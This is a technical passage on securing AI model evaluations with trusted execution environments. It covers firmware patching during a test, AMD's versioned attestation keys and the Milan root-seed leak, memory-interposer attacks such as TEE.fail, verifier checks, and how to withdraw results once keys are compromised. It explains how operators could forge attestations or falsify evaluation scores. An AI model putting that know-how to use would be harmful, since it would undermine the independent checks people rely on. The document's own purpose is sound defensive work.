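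That veto does less harm in an evaluation than in a power station, because the test can stop. The agreement should say that if the parties can't agree on a critical patch, no more results count until they do. The rules for future updates need the same protection as the firmware, since Petrie and Aarne's design could allow an update to change them.

**A second signature** is the simplest form of shared approval. Caliptra, the open security block for processors, can require its firmware to carry the owner's signature as well as the vendor's, so the vendor can't change that firmware without the owner. If the developer owns the server, the evaluator has to hold the owner's key during the test, because otherwise the developer would be the second signer. The signature also protects only components that check for it. For other components, the evaluator can list approved firmware hashes in its verifier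 and reject attestations from any other firmware. An unwanted update could still be installed, but results produced with it wouldn't count.

Shared approval adds little if the approvers can't read the source code. They would be approving a hash, which shows that everyone approved the same file but not that the file is safe. At least one approver should have access to the source under a confidentiality agreement and shouldn't be subject to the same government as the vendor.

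### Freezing or patching during a test

If the evaluator freezes the firmware during an evaluation that lasts several weeks, all the results come from the same system, but any flaw discovered in that time stays unpatched. If the evaluator installs a patch, the firmware measurements change and the verifier needs new reference values. The scores might also change slightly, because an update can alter how a GPU divides up a calculation, and the different rounding can occasionally make a model choose a different word.

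A workable rule is to freeze everything by default and make an exception for flaws that matter to this test:

1. Before the test, install the newest firmware on every component and record the versions.
2. Postpone any patch until the end unless it repairs a flaw that someone in the threat model could use to falsify results, or to read the weights or the tests.
3. If a patch meets that condition, stop the test within one working day. Either the evaluator or the developer may stop it, and both must agree before it resumes.
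4. After patching, measure the effect on the scores and repeat the earlier tests that decide the outcome.

The schedule below applies the rule to 28 days of testing, with another 14 days in reserve. On day 16 a vendor discloses a flaw like EntrySign and the server maker releases a patch.

| Days | Work | Firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Prepare two identical servers, record all versions, and run 400 comparison questions twice | Original |
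| 1–15 | Run the tests on the first server and read the suppliers' security bulletins daily | Original, frozen |
| 16 | Stop the test, save the attestations and firmware images, and shut down the TEE | Original, not in use |
| 17–18 | Check the patch against both suppliers' bulletins and any public log, and install it on the second server | Patched, second server only |
| 19 | Run the 400 questions there and compare the answers | Patched, second server only |
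| 20 | Get both parties' approval, patch the first server, generate new TEE keys and encrypt the weights and tests again | Patched |
| 21–33 | Run the remaining 13 days of tests | Patched, frozen |
| 34–39 | Repeat the decisive tests from days 1–15 | Patched, frozen |
| 40–42 | Write the report, stating the firmware version for each result | Patched, frozen |

The two early runs show how many answers change when the firmware stays the same. Suppose that after the patch, 8 of the 400 answers change from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The score falls by 2/400, or 0.5 percentage points. The standard error is about √(8 + 6)/400, or 0.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 1.3. A fall of 2.3 points would not change the result for a model that passed by 10 points, but it could for one that passed by one point, and in that case the evaluator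 should repeat the whole test on the patched firmware.

A similar score before and after the patch shows that the patch didn't disturb the test, but not that nobody used the flaw during the first 15 days. The equipment makers had the EntrySign fix for 48 days before disclosure, longer than this whole schedule, so someone could have known about a similar flaw from day 1. The decisive tests therefore run again. If every test is decisive, repeating all 15 days of work would extend testing to day 48, and the parties should book that much time.

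The schedule changes if the flaw could have exposed a permanent secret or if the server maker has no patch ready. In the first case, the evaluator would have to replace the processor, because a patch doesn't help once someone has the secret from which a chip derives its keys, as the attack on AMD's Milan processors showed. In the second case, the parties should wait only as long as the reserve allows, then move the test to a server the flaw doesn't affect. They should choose that server before day 1.

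## Proving which firmware version is running

After stopping a test for a firmware patch, an evaluator needs proof, usually obtained remotely, that the server now runs the patched version. A dishonest operator may prefer the old version, whose flaws are public by then. Returning a device to older, vulnerable firmware is called rollback. A signature check alone doesn't prevent it, because the vendor's signature on the old firmware stays valid.

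Vendors give firmware a security version number (SVN), which they raise when an update fixes a security flaw. A verifier can then reject firmware with an SVN below a set minimum. But the firmware itself writes the SVN into the attestation report. If old and new firmware use the same attestation key, an attacker can install the old version, exploit its flaw to extract the key, and sign reports containing any SVN.

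Reports from AMD's early TEEs couldn't reliably prove which firmware version was running, because each chip signed all its reports with one fixed key. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) analysed the firmware behind those reports in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*. An attacker could roll a chip back to flawed firmware, extract the key and forge a report for any version. Updating the firmware afterwards didn't help, because the key stayed the same.

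### Blocking old firmware or denying it the new key

One defence uses one-way fuses to record the lowest SVN that a chip will accept. The start-up code reads the fuses and blocks anything older. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, so the operator can't undo the change, but the vendor can't either if an update turns out to be faulty. Fuses also run out, so if each increase burns one, a chip with 32 fuses allows 32 increases in its lifetime. The defence has no effect until someone burns the fuse, so a chip running the newest firmware can still accept the old version at the next restart.

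The other defence lets old firmware run but gives it a different attestation key. The verifier then establishes the version from the key, and the version number in the report only indicates which key to expect. This uses up no fuses and lets an operator return to an earlier version if an update causes trouble. However, all the keys come from one root secret, which must stay out of reach of every firmware version the vendor has ever signed.

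A chip can use both fuses and separate keys. The fuses would stop known-bad firmware from starting, and the keys would limit the damage if an attacker got past the fuses, for example by disturbing the supply voltage during the check.

### AMD's Versioned Chip Endorsement Key

AMD introduced version-dependent keys with SEV-SNP on its EPYC Milan server processors. The signing key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), is derived from a 256-bit root seed *S* in the chip's fuses. AMD intended only the start-up code in read-only memory to have access to that seed.

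The start-up code treats *S* as the seed for version 255, the highest that an 8-bit number allows, and hashes once for each step down:

seed(255) = *S*, and seed(*v* − 1) = *H*(seed(*v*)), so seed(*v*) = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*S*).

The exponent gives the number of times the chip applies the hash function *H*. It takes 245 hashes to compute the seed for version 10 and 244 for version 11. Firmware at version 10 can keep hashing to compute the seeds for version 9 and below, but it would have to reverse the hash to get the seed for version 11. Before the start-up code hands over control, it locks *S* until the next restart and erases the seeds above the current version.

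Milan has three layers of updatable code in this scheme, each with its own SVN. They are the security processor's bootloader (version *b*), the SEV firmware that manages the TEEs and writes the reports (version *f*), and the microcode (version *m*). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains how AMD links them. The output of each layer is the starting seed for the next:

*T*₁ = *H*(0 ‖ *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵇ(*S*))

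*T*₂ = *H*(0 ‖ *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᶠ(*T*₁))

*T*₃ = *H*(0 ‖ *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵐ(*T*₂))

Here 0 is a fixed string of zeros, and *T*₃ determines the VCEK. For a bootloader at version 4, SEV firmware at 29 and microcode at 222, the chip takes 251, 226 and 33 steps down, plus one joining hash per layer, for a total of 513 hashes.

The zeros prevent a higher version in one layer from offsetting a lower version in another. Without them, each joining hash would be the same as any other hash in the chain, and the key would depend only on the total number of hashes. A bootloader at version 3 with SEV firmware at 30 would then have the same key as a bootloader at 4 with firmware at 29.

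The layers aren't equally important. An attacker who controls an old bootloader at version 0 holds that version's *T*₁, which is the top of the next layer's chain. They can compute the key for bootloader 0 combined with any SEV firmware and any microcode, but they can't compute any key for bootloader 4. A verifier therefore needs to set a minimum version for every layer, because one that sets a minimum for the SEV firmware alone could accept a forgery.

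To check a report, the verifier needs the certificate for the chip and firmware versions listed in it. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes an online service, run by AMD, that supplies a certificate for each combination of processor and firmware versions, along with the certificates that link it to AMD's root. The request contains the product line, the chip's identifier and the version numbers, according to the documentation of a verifier library on pkg.go.dev. If someone signs a report with the key for version 28 but writes 29 in it, the verifier fetches the certificate for 29, which contains a different public key, so the signature check fails.

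The request doesn't contain a public key, so AMD must be able to supply the right one without getting it from the chip. Three 8-bit numbers allow about 16.8 million combinations per chip, which suggests that AMD keeps *S*, or something else it can derive the keys from, rather than a list of every key. If so, a thief could also look for the seeds at AMD.

Asad and colleagues describe four sets of version numbers in each report, which are easy to confuse:

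| Field | What it records | Use in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The versions running now | Confirm that the operator installed the patch |
| Reported | The versions from which the chip derived the signing key | Enforce the minimum, because the signature depends on this field |
| Committed | The floor below which the platform should refuse to return | See whether the operator has given up the option of going back |
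| Launch | The versions running when the TEE started | Catch a TEE that started on vulnerable firmware before a live update |

The reported firmware versions can lag behind the current ones because AMD's service takes time to provide new certificates after an update. Until those certificates are available, the new firmware can sign with an older key, which it can compute by applying the hash more times.

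The operator controls two of these fields. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes one command that commits the installed firmware, which prevents a return to earlier versions, and another that sets the reported version. A dishonest operator gains little from the second command, because it can make the firmware look older than it is but can't give the machine a key for firmware newer than what it runs.

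### How the root seed leaked on EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin extracted the secret *S* from Milan processors using software alone. Their attack requires administrator control of the server, the ability to rewrite its firmware storage, and an old AMD-signed bootloader. An operator normally has the first two, and the bootloader is in firmware that AMD released years ago.

The attack began by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to take control of the security processor. Milan's signature check covered the encrypted firmware file but not the decrypted code, so a valid signature didn't guarantee what would run. AMD had responded by raising the bootloader's SVN and no longer distributing encrypted firmware. However, the start-up code can't be changed, and Milan doesn't prevent an operator from reinstalling the old bootloader. The old bootloader receives only the seed for its own low version,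 so up to this point the versioned key worked as AMD designed it.

The second flaw was that firmware could write to the fuses that hold the seed *S*. A hardware lock stops firmware from reading these fuses, and Shen and Qin confirmed that the lock works. However, the error check that could have detected changes to the seed was switched off, and they found two independent ways to recover the seed by using the write access.

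Someone with *S* can compute the VCEK for any version, including ones AMD hasn't released, and can sign reports on an ordinary computer. The reports pass because AMD's certificates for those keys are genuine. A firmware update can't undo the theft, nor can it prevent the theft, because an operator can go back to the old bootloader, take the seed and reinstall the newest firmware before the evaluation.

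Milan was already a poor choice for evaluations that the developer hosts. Shen and Qin cite a 2021 attack that extracted the same kind of seed from AMD's first three server generations by disturbing the supply voltage. That attack usually required opening the case. The new attack also works for an intruder who has taken over the server's management controller from another country.

In April 2026, AMD replied to the report on the fuse flaw that an internal expert believed no action was necessary, because the attacker must first exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. The paper's appendix quotes the reply. AMD's bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, covers only how an attacker gets into the security processor, not the fuse flaw. It describes this as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is "not possible on modern firmware".

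The bulletin is right about a machine that stays on modern firmware. But SEV-SNP treats the operator as an adversary, and the operator chooses which firmware to install, so needing old firmware isn't much of an obstacle. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP also advertises protection against rollback. Asad and colleagues note that the attack exploited a chain of firmware flaws, not a weakness in the key derivation. That seems correct, but a verifier cannot tell the resulting forgeries from real reports.

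The bulletin also lists the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors, which share Milan's start-up code but have no versioned key. AMD recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to their firmware storage. Shen and Qin point out that someone could install an altered bootloader before delivery and the machine would still start normally. Writing an official image to the firmware storage removes the altered bootloader. A buyer of a used Milan server should do this too, although it doesn't help if a previous owner kept a copy of *S*.

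### What a verifier should require

AMD's next two generations, Genoa and Turin, also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the method Shen and Qin used to run code on the security processor. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether these generations' fuses have the same write flaw, so it can't be ruled out. Such a test requires another way to run code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes issues that could let someone with physical access do this, and lists fixes from December 2025 for Milan and Genoa, among others.

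Some attacks forge reports without the root seed. *Fabricked*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, misdirects the security processor's memory traffic during start-up, so the chip reports protection that it never set up. Tom's Hardware reports that the team confirmed the attack on AMD's Turin processors and that AMD also issued updates for Milan and Genoa (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) forges valid reports by corrupting the same routing in a new way.

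Versioned keys help against flaws of this kind because once AMD fixes the flaw and raises the SVN, a machine on vulnerable firmware can't sign as a patched one. The table converts AMD's published minimums to decimal. The SEV firmware column comes from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers Fabricked. The microcode column comes from AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, which covers a flaw that let a host corrupt programs inside a TEE.

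| Processor series | Minimum SEV firmware SVN | Minimum microcode SVN |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Milan) | 29, with mitigation bit 4 set | 222, or 71 for Milan-X |
| EPYC 9004 (Genoa) | 28 | 86, or 81 for Genoa-X and 27 for Bergamo |
| EPYC 9005 (Turin) | 5 | 81, or 78 for Turin Dense |

Each of these numbers applies only to its own processor model. Microcode at version 100 would be outdated on a Milan but acceptable on a Milan-X. The numbers also date from before Mior, so an evaluator should check for a newer bulletin. A version number doesn't reflect every fix, so the verifier also has to check separate bits. The Milan update against Fabricked has its own mitigation bit, and AMD uses a bit in the report's platform information to identify the fixes for code execution on the security processor.

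None of these checks stops someone who has a Milan chip's seed, so the safest policy is to refuse all Milan chips. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) states that each product has its own root key and root certificate, so a verifier can remove Milan's root certificate from its trusted list and keep the others. Refusing Milan would be expensive for a cloud company with thousands of Milan servers, but an evaluator who needs one or two machines can use newer ones.

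For Genoa and Turin, the verifier should set a minimum version for every layer and check both the reported and launch versions against it. Asad and colleagues note that newer chips add a component to the version field, so the verifier also needs the right format for each processor family.

The verifier should also insist on a VCEK signature. AMD offers cloud companies an alternative key, the VLEK, which doesn't reveal which chip signed. AMD keeps the seeds for these keys and supplies them to the companies' machines. The library's request for a VLEK certificate has no chip identifier, so one key apparently serves many of a company's machines. Anyone who stole that key from one server could sign for all of them, and an evaluator couldn't accept signatures only from chips it had registered.

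### Intel and NVIDIA

Intel's TDX also relies on version-dependent keys. Each processor derives a provisioning certification key, which is used to authenticate the machine's attestations. The key depends on a secret in the processor's fuses and on the security version numbers (SVNs) of its microcode and of the small Intel program that uses the key. Older versions can't compute the keys of newer ones. Intel also publishes a signed list that marks each combination of versions as current, outdated or revoked, so verifiers don't have to look up minimum versions in separate bulletins.

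The TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines, has its own SVN, which doesn't affect the certification key. The processor records this SVN when the module loads, and the module can't change it afterwards.

This design helped in 2018, after researchers used the Foreshadow flaw to extract attestation keys from SGX, Intel's older TEE. Intel released new microcode with a higher SVN, and updated machines obtained new keys. The design doesn't help against the TEE.fail attack, which according to Shen and Qin can extract the complete provisioning certification key on TDX. The stolen key can belong to fully updated firmware, so verifiers can't exclude it by requiring a minimum version. Intel could raise the SVN to change the key, but the same attack could extract the new one.

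NVIDIA has published less about its GPUs. Its verification software checks that a firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate chain matches the one in the report, which resembles the DICE approach of tying keys to code. It also compares the measurements with reference values for each firmware release. NVIDIA's open driver code reads a version number from fuses on some recent GPUs, so the chips probably block old firmware too. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said when it burns those fuses, or whether firmware could write to the fuses that hold the identity key. After what happened on Milan, an evaluator should ask NVIDIA about both in writing.

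### Who can reach the root secret

A version-dependent key protects against old firmware only while the root secret stays secret. AMD's hash chain had no known fault, but Milan's protection still failed completely. It's therefore more useful to compare these schemes by who can access the root secret, and whether anyone can replace it, than by how they derive the keys.

| Scheme | Who can reach the root secret by design | Publicly known theft | Can anyone replace it? |
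|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's older fixed key | The security processor's firmware | Yes | Only with a new processor |
| AMD's VCEK | Start-up code in read-only memory, and apparently AMD | Yes, up to Milan | Only with a new processor |
| Intel's certification key | The processor's internal logic, and Intel, which stores a copy | Yes, on a low-power chip without TDX | No, though a higher SVN changes the derived key |
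| NVIDIA's GPU identity key | Not fully documented | None | Only with a new GPU |

Shen and Qin suggest several fixes for future chips. The simplest are a hardware lock that prevents writing to the seed's fuses and an error check that is always on. AMD could also make the key depend on the firmware's measurement, as DICE does. New firmware then couldn't sign with an older version's key, and AMD couldn't release two builds under one SVN.

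Caliptra, the open security block, also lets the owner burn fresh random bits into the chip after delivery. The chip then derives a second identity key from those bits and the factory secret together, so neither the vendor nor someone who copied the factory secret can compute that key. An evaluator would have to burn the bits before handing the server to the operator and then sign its own certificate for the new key. A flaw like Milan's could still expose both secrets, because both are in the same chip's fuses.

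## Accepting a device's evidence, and withdrawing results when trust fails

Registered chips, seals and versioned keys protect an evaluation only if a verifier checks them before the developer releases its weights and the evaluator releases its tests. The verifier also has to keep the evidence, because a key may later turn out to have been stolen, and someone will then have to decide which past results still count.

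### What to check before releasing the weights

Suppose a server runs one TEE and eight GPUs. The developer and the evaluator should each run the following checks on their own computers. Releasing the weights comes last because, unlike a wrong score, which can be corrected, a copy of the weights can't be taken back.

1. **Send a fresh random value.** The verifier picks a random number *n*, typically 256 bits long. The TEE must return it in the signed report, along with the public key *pk* that it has just generated. Without this step, the operator could record a report while the server runs approved firmware and replay it after installing something else. An old pass would then look like a new one.

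2. **Check the signature and the certificate chain.** The chain must end in a root key that the verifier already holds, not one that arrives with the report. Otherwise anyone with a laptop could write a report containing the right hashes and any score they liked.

3. **Check revocation.** The verifier asks whether the vendor has withdrawn any certificate in the chain, and consults its own list of keys it no longer trusts. If it skips this step, it will accept a result signed with a key already known to be stolen. Some software carries on when it can't reach the vendor's revocation service, so an attacker who can block the connection can defeat the check. In an evaluation, the verifier should treat a missing answer as a refusal.

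4. **Match the device to the list of accepted machines.** The verifier compares the processor's identifier and the GPUs' long-term public keys with those it recorded when it inspected the server. Without such a list, it would accept a false score signed with a key that someone had extracted from any genuine chip, anywhere in the world.

5. **Compare the measurements with the reference values.** If the verifier doesn't, an accepted machine could run an altered test program that marks every answer as safe. The verifier must also read the settings in the report. TEEs usually have a debugging mode that weakens their isolation, and approved software offers little protection in that mode.

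6. **Apply a minimum version to every layer of firmware.** Otherwise the approved software might run on firmware with a published flaw. An operator could use the flaw to change the score in memory while every measurement stayed correct. The verifier must also check the flags that record some fixes separately. One of them, as Asad and colleagues note, shows whether AMD's start-up memory check against the BadRAM attack finished.

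7. **Check the processor and the GPUs together.** The TEE obtains a report from each GPU, *g*₁ to *g*₈, each of which also contains *n*. It then places HASH(*n* ‖ *pk* ‖ *g*₁ ‖ … ‖ *g*₈) in the free field of its own report. The verifier checks all nine reports and recomputes the hash. If it checked only the processor, the model could run on an unprotected GPU, where the operator could read the weights or change the answers. If it checked only the GPUs, it wouldn't know what computer they were attached to.

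8. **Release the weights and the tests.** Each party encrypts its files to the *pk* in the report that has just passed. If the evaluator sends the tests before the checks finish, they may leak and inflate the next score.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed how the seventh step can fail. They forged a processor's report and passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running the workload without TEE protection. Combining the reports in a hash doesn't stop an attacker who can forge the processor's report, because that attacker can compute the hash too. The list of accepted machines would stop the attacker unless the stolen key belonged to a listed machine.

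The checks cover the server only at the moment it answers, so the verifier should repeat them with a new random value after every restart and when the final score arrives. It should save the complete reports, certificates, revocation answers and reference values, because it can't recheck a bare "passed" result if the minimum version is later raised.

### Where reference values come from

If the TEE's software has a reproducible build, the evaluator can compute the reference value independently. For closed firmware, the evaluator depends on the supplier for that value, and a server contains firmware from many suppliers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has therefore been developing a common format for reference values called the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, or CoRIM.

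A CoRIM is a compact file, normally signed by its issuer. Its reference values are entries of the form

(vendor, model, firmware layer) → expected measurement.

The file can also name its issuer and validity period. The verifier checks the signature, finds the entry for each part in the device's report and compares the measurements. It should reject any part that has no entry, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the comparison by using an unlisted part.

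NVIDIA publishes CoRIM files for its network cards. For GPUs, it has used an older Trusted Computing Group format, with separate files for the driver and the vBIOS (the GPU's built-in firmware). NVIDIA generates the vBIOS file when it builds that firmware.

A validly signed file can list firmware with a known flaw, so the evaluator should keep a short list of versions it still accepts. The developer and evaluator should also download the files separately and compare them, in case the supplier has given one customer a different file.

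### When the vendor also runs the verifier

NVIDIA offers a Remote Attestation Service that receives a GPU's signed measurements, compares them with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a verdict. NVIDIA already makes the chip, certifies its key and publishes the expected values, and with this service it also decides whether the chip passes. A mistake or a secret government order at any of these steps could produce a false pass, and no outsider performs a check that might expose it.

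Evaluators can instead run NVIDIA's open-source verification software on their own computers. That way they don't have to rely on NVIDIA's verdict, and they have the original evidence to re-examine later. They still rely on NVIDIA for the chip, the certificate and the reference values.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a current example of large-scale checking run by a vendor. NVIDIA presented it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring GPUs in data centres. Software on each server collects data on power use, temperature and faults. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, it also obtains signed measurements daily or on demand and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service. These integrity checks do not work on Hopper GPUs, which include the H100s used in OpenMined's pilot and AVERI's test.

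Fleet Intelligence later became a tool for export control. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* reported in 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

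On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced a wider requirement, making Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "non-US Neocloud providers", according to its statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI computing, so the rule doesn't cover every cloud company outside the United States. NVIDIA says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency.

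The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said how many belong to generations that support attestation. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't say exactly how an audit would check location.

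A pass from Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that a genuine GPU had approved firmware at the time of the check. It doesn't show which model ran or which tests were run on it, and daily checks can miss a change made between them.

The location estimate is also too coarse for an evaluation. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose signed reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the request can be at most about 500 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so this limit can help show that a chip hasn't left a region. It can't distinguish a guarded data centre from a workshop across town, and anyone who has extracted the chip's key can answer from anywhere.

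### BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Between December 2024 and October 2025, researchers disclosed three inexpensive ways to attack TEEs by tampering with a server's memory. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory.

| | BadRAM (2024) | Battering RAM (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
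| Access needed | The memory module's identification chip, sometimes through software | The memory connection on the motherboard | The memory connection, plus control of the host's software |
| Equipment cost | About $10 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attacker gains | The ability to defeat AMD's attestation | Access to protected memory, including Intel SGX attestation keys | The Intel key that certifies SGX and TDX attestations, and keys held by software in an AMD TEE |
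| Vendor's response | AMD added a check at start-up | Outside the threat model | Outside the threat model |

BadRAM doesn't always require physical access to the server. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* says that an attacker can instead use either administrator-level software access, if the memory module doesn't follow the standard, or control over the system that approves firmware updates. AMD rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10, or medium, partly because the scoring system rates flaws lower if they require privileged access. An evaluation's operator already has that access, so the evaluator should look at what an attack requires and not rely on its rating.

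AMD's start-up check stopped BadRAM but not Battering RAM, an attack developed partly by the same team. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that their interposer behaves normally during start-up and redirects protected memory addresses only after someone flips a switch. A flag showing that the start-up check finished would therefore be accurate, but the memory could become unsafe later. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

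TEE.fail extended such attacks to current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The threat had seemed remote because earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. They obtained Intel's certification key by observing a single signing operation.

On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the demonstration extracted a signing key from software inside the TEE, but not the chip's attestation key. An attacker who stole the Attestable Audits protocol's private key *sk* this way would still need another attack to forge the hardware's signature on a score. AMD's newest protection didn't prevent the extraction because it hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from a probe on the memory connection.

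Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Those were the server generations that offered TDX at the time, and AVERI's test of Google's model ran on TDX. Google controlled physical access to that machine, though nobody has suggested that anyone attacked it.

Intel says it still considers attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar answer to a report from researchers including the Battering RAM team.

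An evaluation that the developer hosts therefore needs some other protection. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain services have responded by checking that a server is in a trusted cloud, or by accepting only listed processors kept in secure locations. An evaluator can do the same if an independent party has guarded those processors since before anyone could have attached a probe. Otherwise, an attestation from the affected hardware adds little assurance beyond the developer's own word.

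### Revoking a key and finding its results

When a key or firmware version can no longer be trusted, the evaluator should immediately block it in its own verifier. The vendor may take months to revoke it, or may decide not to. After TEE.fail, a vendor could not know which chips' keys someone had secretly copied. AMD's certificates for stolen Milan keys still look valid.

The evaluator should block every key the attacker could have obtained, and no others. A broken seal casts doubt on one server. A firmware flaw that doesn't expose the root secret affects only the versions that contain it, and the evaluator can exclude those by raising the minimum accepted version. If someone compromises a factory's certifying authority, every certificate from that authority is in doubt. The Milan flaw affects the whole processor family.

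The evaluator then searches its saved evidence for every result that relied on a blocked key, version or authority. A result from a server with eight GPUs depends on at least nine device keys, and the evaluator reviews the result if any of them is blocked. The search should also include results that depend on an affected result. For example, if a TEE signed a statement about which large model a smaller one came from, and that TEE's key can no longer be trusted, later tests of the smaller model are also in doubt.

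### Which results can stand

A date in a signed result is useless once someone has stolen the key, because the thief can sign any date. An independent log gives better evidence. If other parties recorded the result's hash at time *t*₂, the signed result must have existed by then. The verifier's random value *n*, issued at time *t*₁, shows that the signature isn't older than that. The signature was therefore made between *t*₁ and *t*₂, provided the verifier kept *n* secret until *t*₁ and nobody altered the log.

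The result survives this particular failure if *t*₂ is earlier than *t*₀, the first date on which an attack was possible. Software publishers use the same idea when they have an outside service timestamp their signatures, so that old programs stay valid after a signing key fails. Finding *t*₀ is the hard part, and it depends on what failed:

| Failure | Earliest possible attack, *t*₀ | Results that can stand |
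|---|---|---|
| Someone broke a server's seal | Just after the last inspection that found it intact | Those logged by that inspection |
| A firmware update introduced a flaw | When anyone outside the vendor's trusted staff could first run the update | Those logged before then |
| An intruder entered a certifying authority | The first sign of the intruder, if the authority's records are reliable | Those logged before then, or none if the records aren't reliable |
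| A server left guarded custody | The moment it left | Those logged before it left |
| The chip had the flaw from the start | When an attacker could first get the chip | Usually none, unless custody of the server rules out the attack |

### The Milan calendar

Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors shows how much depends on the choice of *t*₀. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, they reported the first flaw to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May. For those 126 days, verifiers had no public notice that anyone could exploit the flaw through software alone. Shen and Qin reported the second flaw, which exposed the root seed, on 8 April.

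Suppose an evaluator produced two results a week on a Milan server during the 52 weeks before 12 May, or 104 in all. The number in doubt depends on when the evaluator assumes the danger began:

| Assumed start | Event on that date | Results in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2026 | AMD publishes its bulletin | 0 |
| 8 April 2026 | The researchers report the second flaw | About 10 |
| 6 January 2026 | The researchers report the first flaw | 36 |
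| November 2021 | AMD first mentions the decryption flaw | 104 |

The evaluator should treat all 104 as doubtful. The researchers must have found each flaw before they reported it, and someone else could have found it earlier without reporting it. AMD's 2021 bulletin gave no technical details, but attackers could learn from it where to look. Shen and Qin chose their target by searching old AMD bulletins. An operator willing to open the case could also have already got in using the 2021 voltage attack, which needs neither of the new flaws.

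A disclosure date therefore shows when the public learned of a flaw, not when an attacker could first have used it. Other flaws can stay secret for years. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits for undisclosed software flaws and estimated that they lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. The exploits came from one private source and mostly targeted ordinary software, so the figure may not apply to processor firmware. It is still a good reason not to assume that nobody knew of a flaw before it was reported.

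An embargo can be worthwhile, because publishing a flaw before a fix exists would help attackers. Evaluators can reduce the harm to themselves by asking vendors to include them among the customers who receive confidential warnings. A warned evaluator could pause its tests without saying why. But the warning wouldn't reveal attacks that happened before the vendor knew about the flaw.

### Rerunning tests and publishing corrections

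The evaluator should first rerun the results that people still rely on, such as a pass that allowed a model to go on sale. The rerun needs hardware that the failure doesn't affect and a model whose hash matches the original's. If the attacker could have read the tests, it also needs new questions, because the developer may have trained on the old ones. If the weights could have leaked, the evaluator must tell the developer, because a rerun can't undo a leak.

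A rerun with new questions rarely gives exactly the same score. Suppose a model answered 80% of 500 questions safely the first time. That score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Two scores that differ only by chance would therefore usually be within 5 points of each other. A drop of 12 points probably has another cause. The new questions may be harder, or someone may have falsified the first score. Running a few other models on both sets of questions, on trusted hardware, would help the evaluator tell which, as long as those models haven't trained on either set.

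If the developer has deleted the weights or refuses a rerun, the evaluator should mark the result as unconfirmed rather than false, because a flaw that made forgery possible doesn't show that anyone forged anything.

A transparency log doesn't allow deletion, so the evaluator publishes a correction by adding a signed entry that refers to the old one. Software that relies on the log must check for these corrections. In the Attestable Audits protocol, a TEE that serves a model attaches the audit result to every answer, so it could keep sending out a withdrawn pass unless it rechecks the log. Before testing, the evaluator and developer should agree on who may withdraw a result and how quickly the public must be told that a result is under review.

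For the 104 Milan results, the correction should state which processor failed, why the evaluator dates the risk from 2021, and whether the evaluator found any sign of an actual attack. It should then list the scores that a rerun confirmed, those that changed, and those that nobody could rerun.

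## When the parties do not trust the same manufacturer

Rerunning a doubtful result requires hardware that both parties trust. Two companies in one country can usually find some, but a Chinese developer and an American evaluator might not, because nearly every candidate chip comes from a company that one of their governments could give orders to.

### China's questions about the H20

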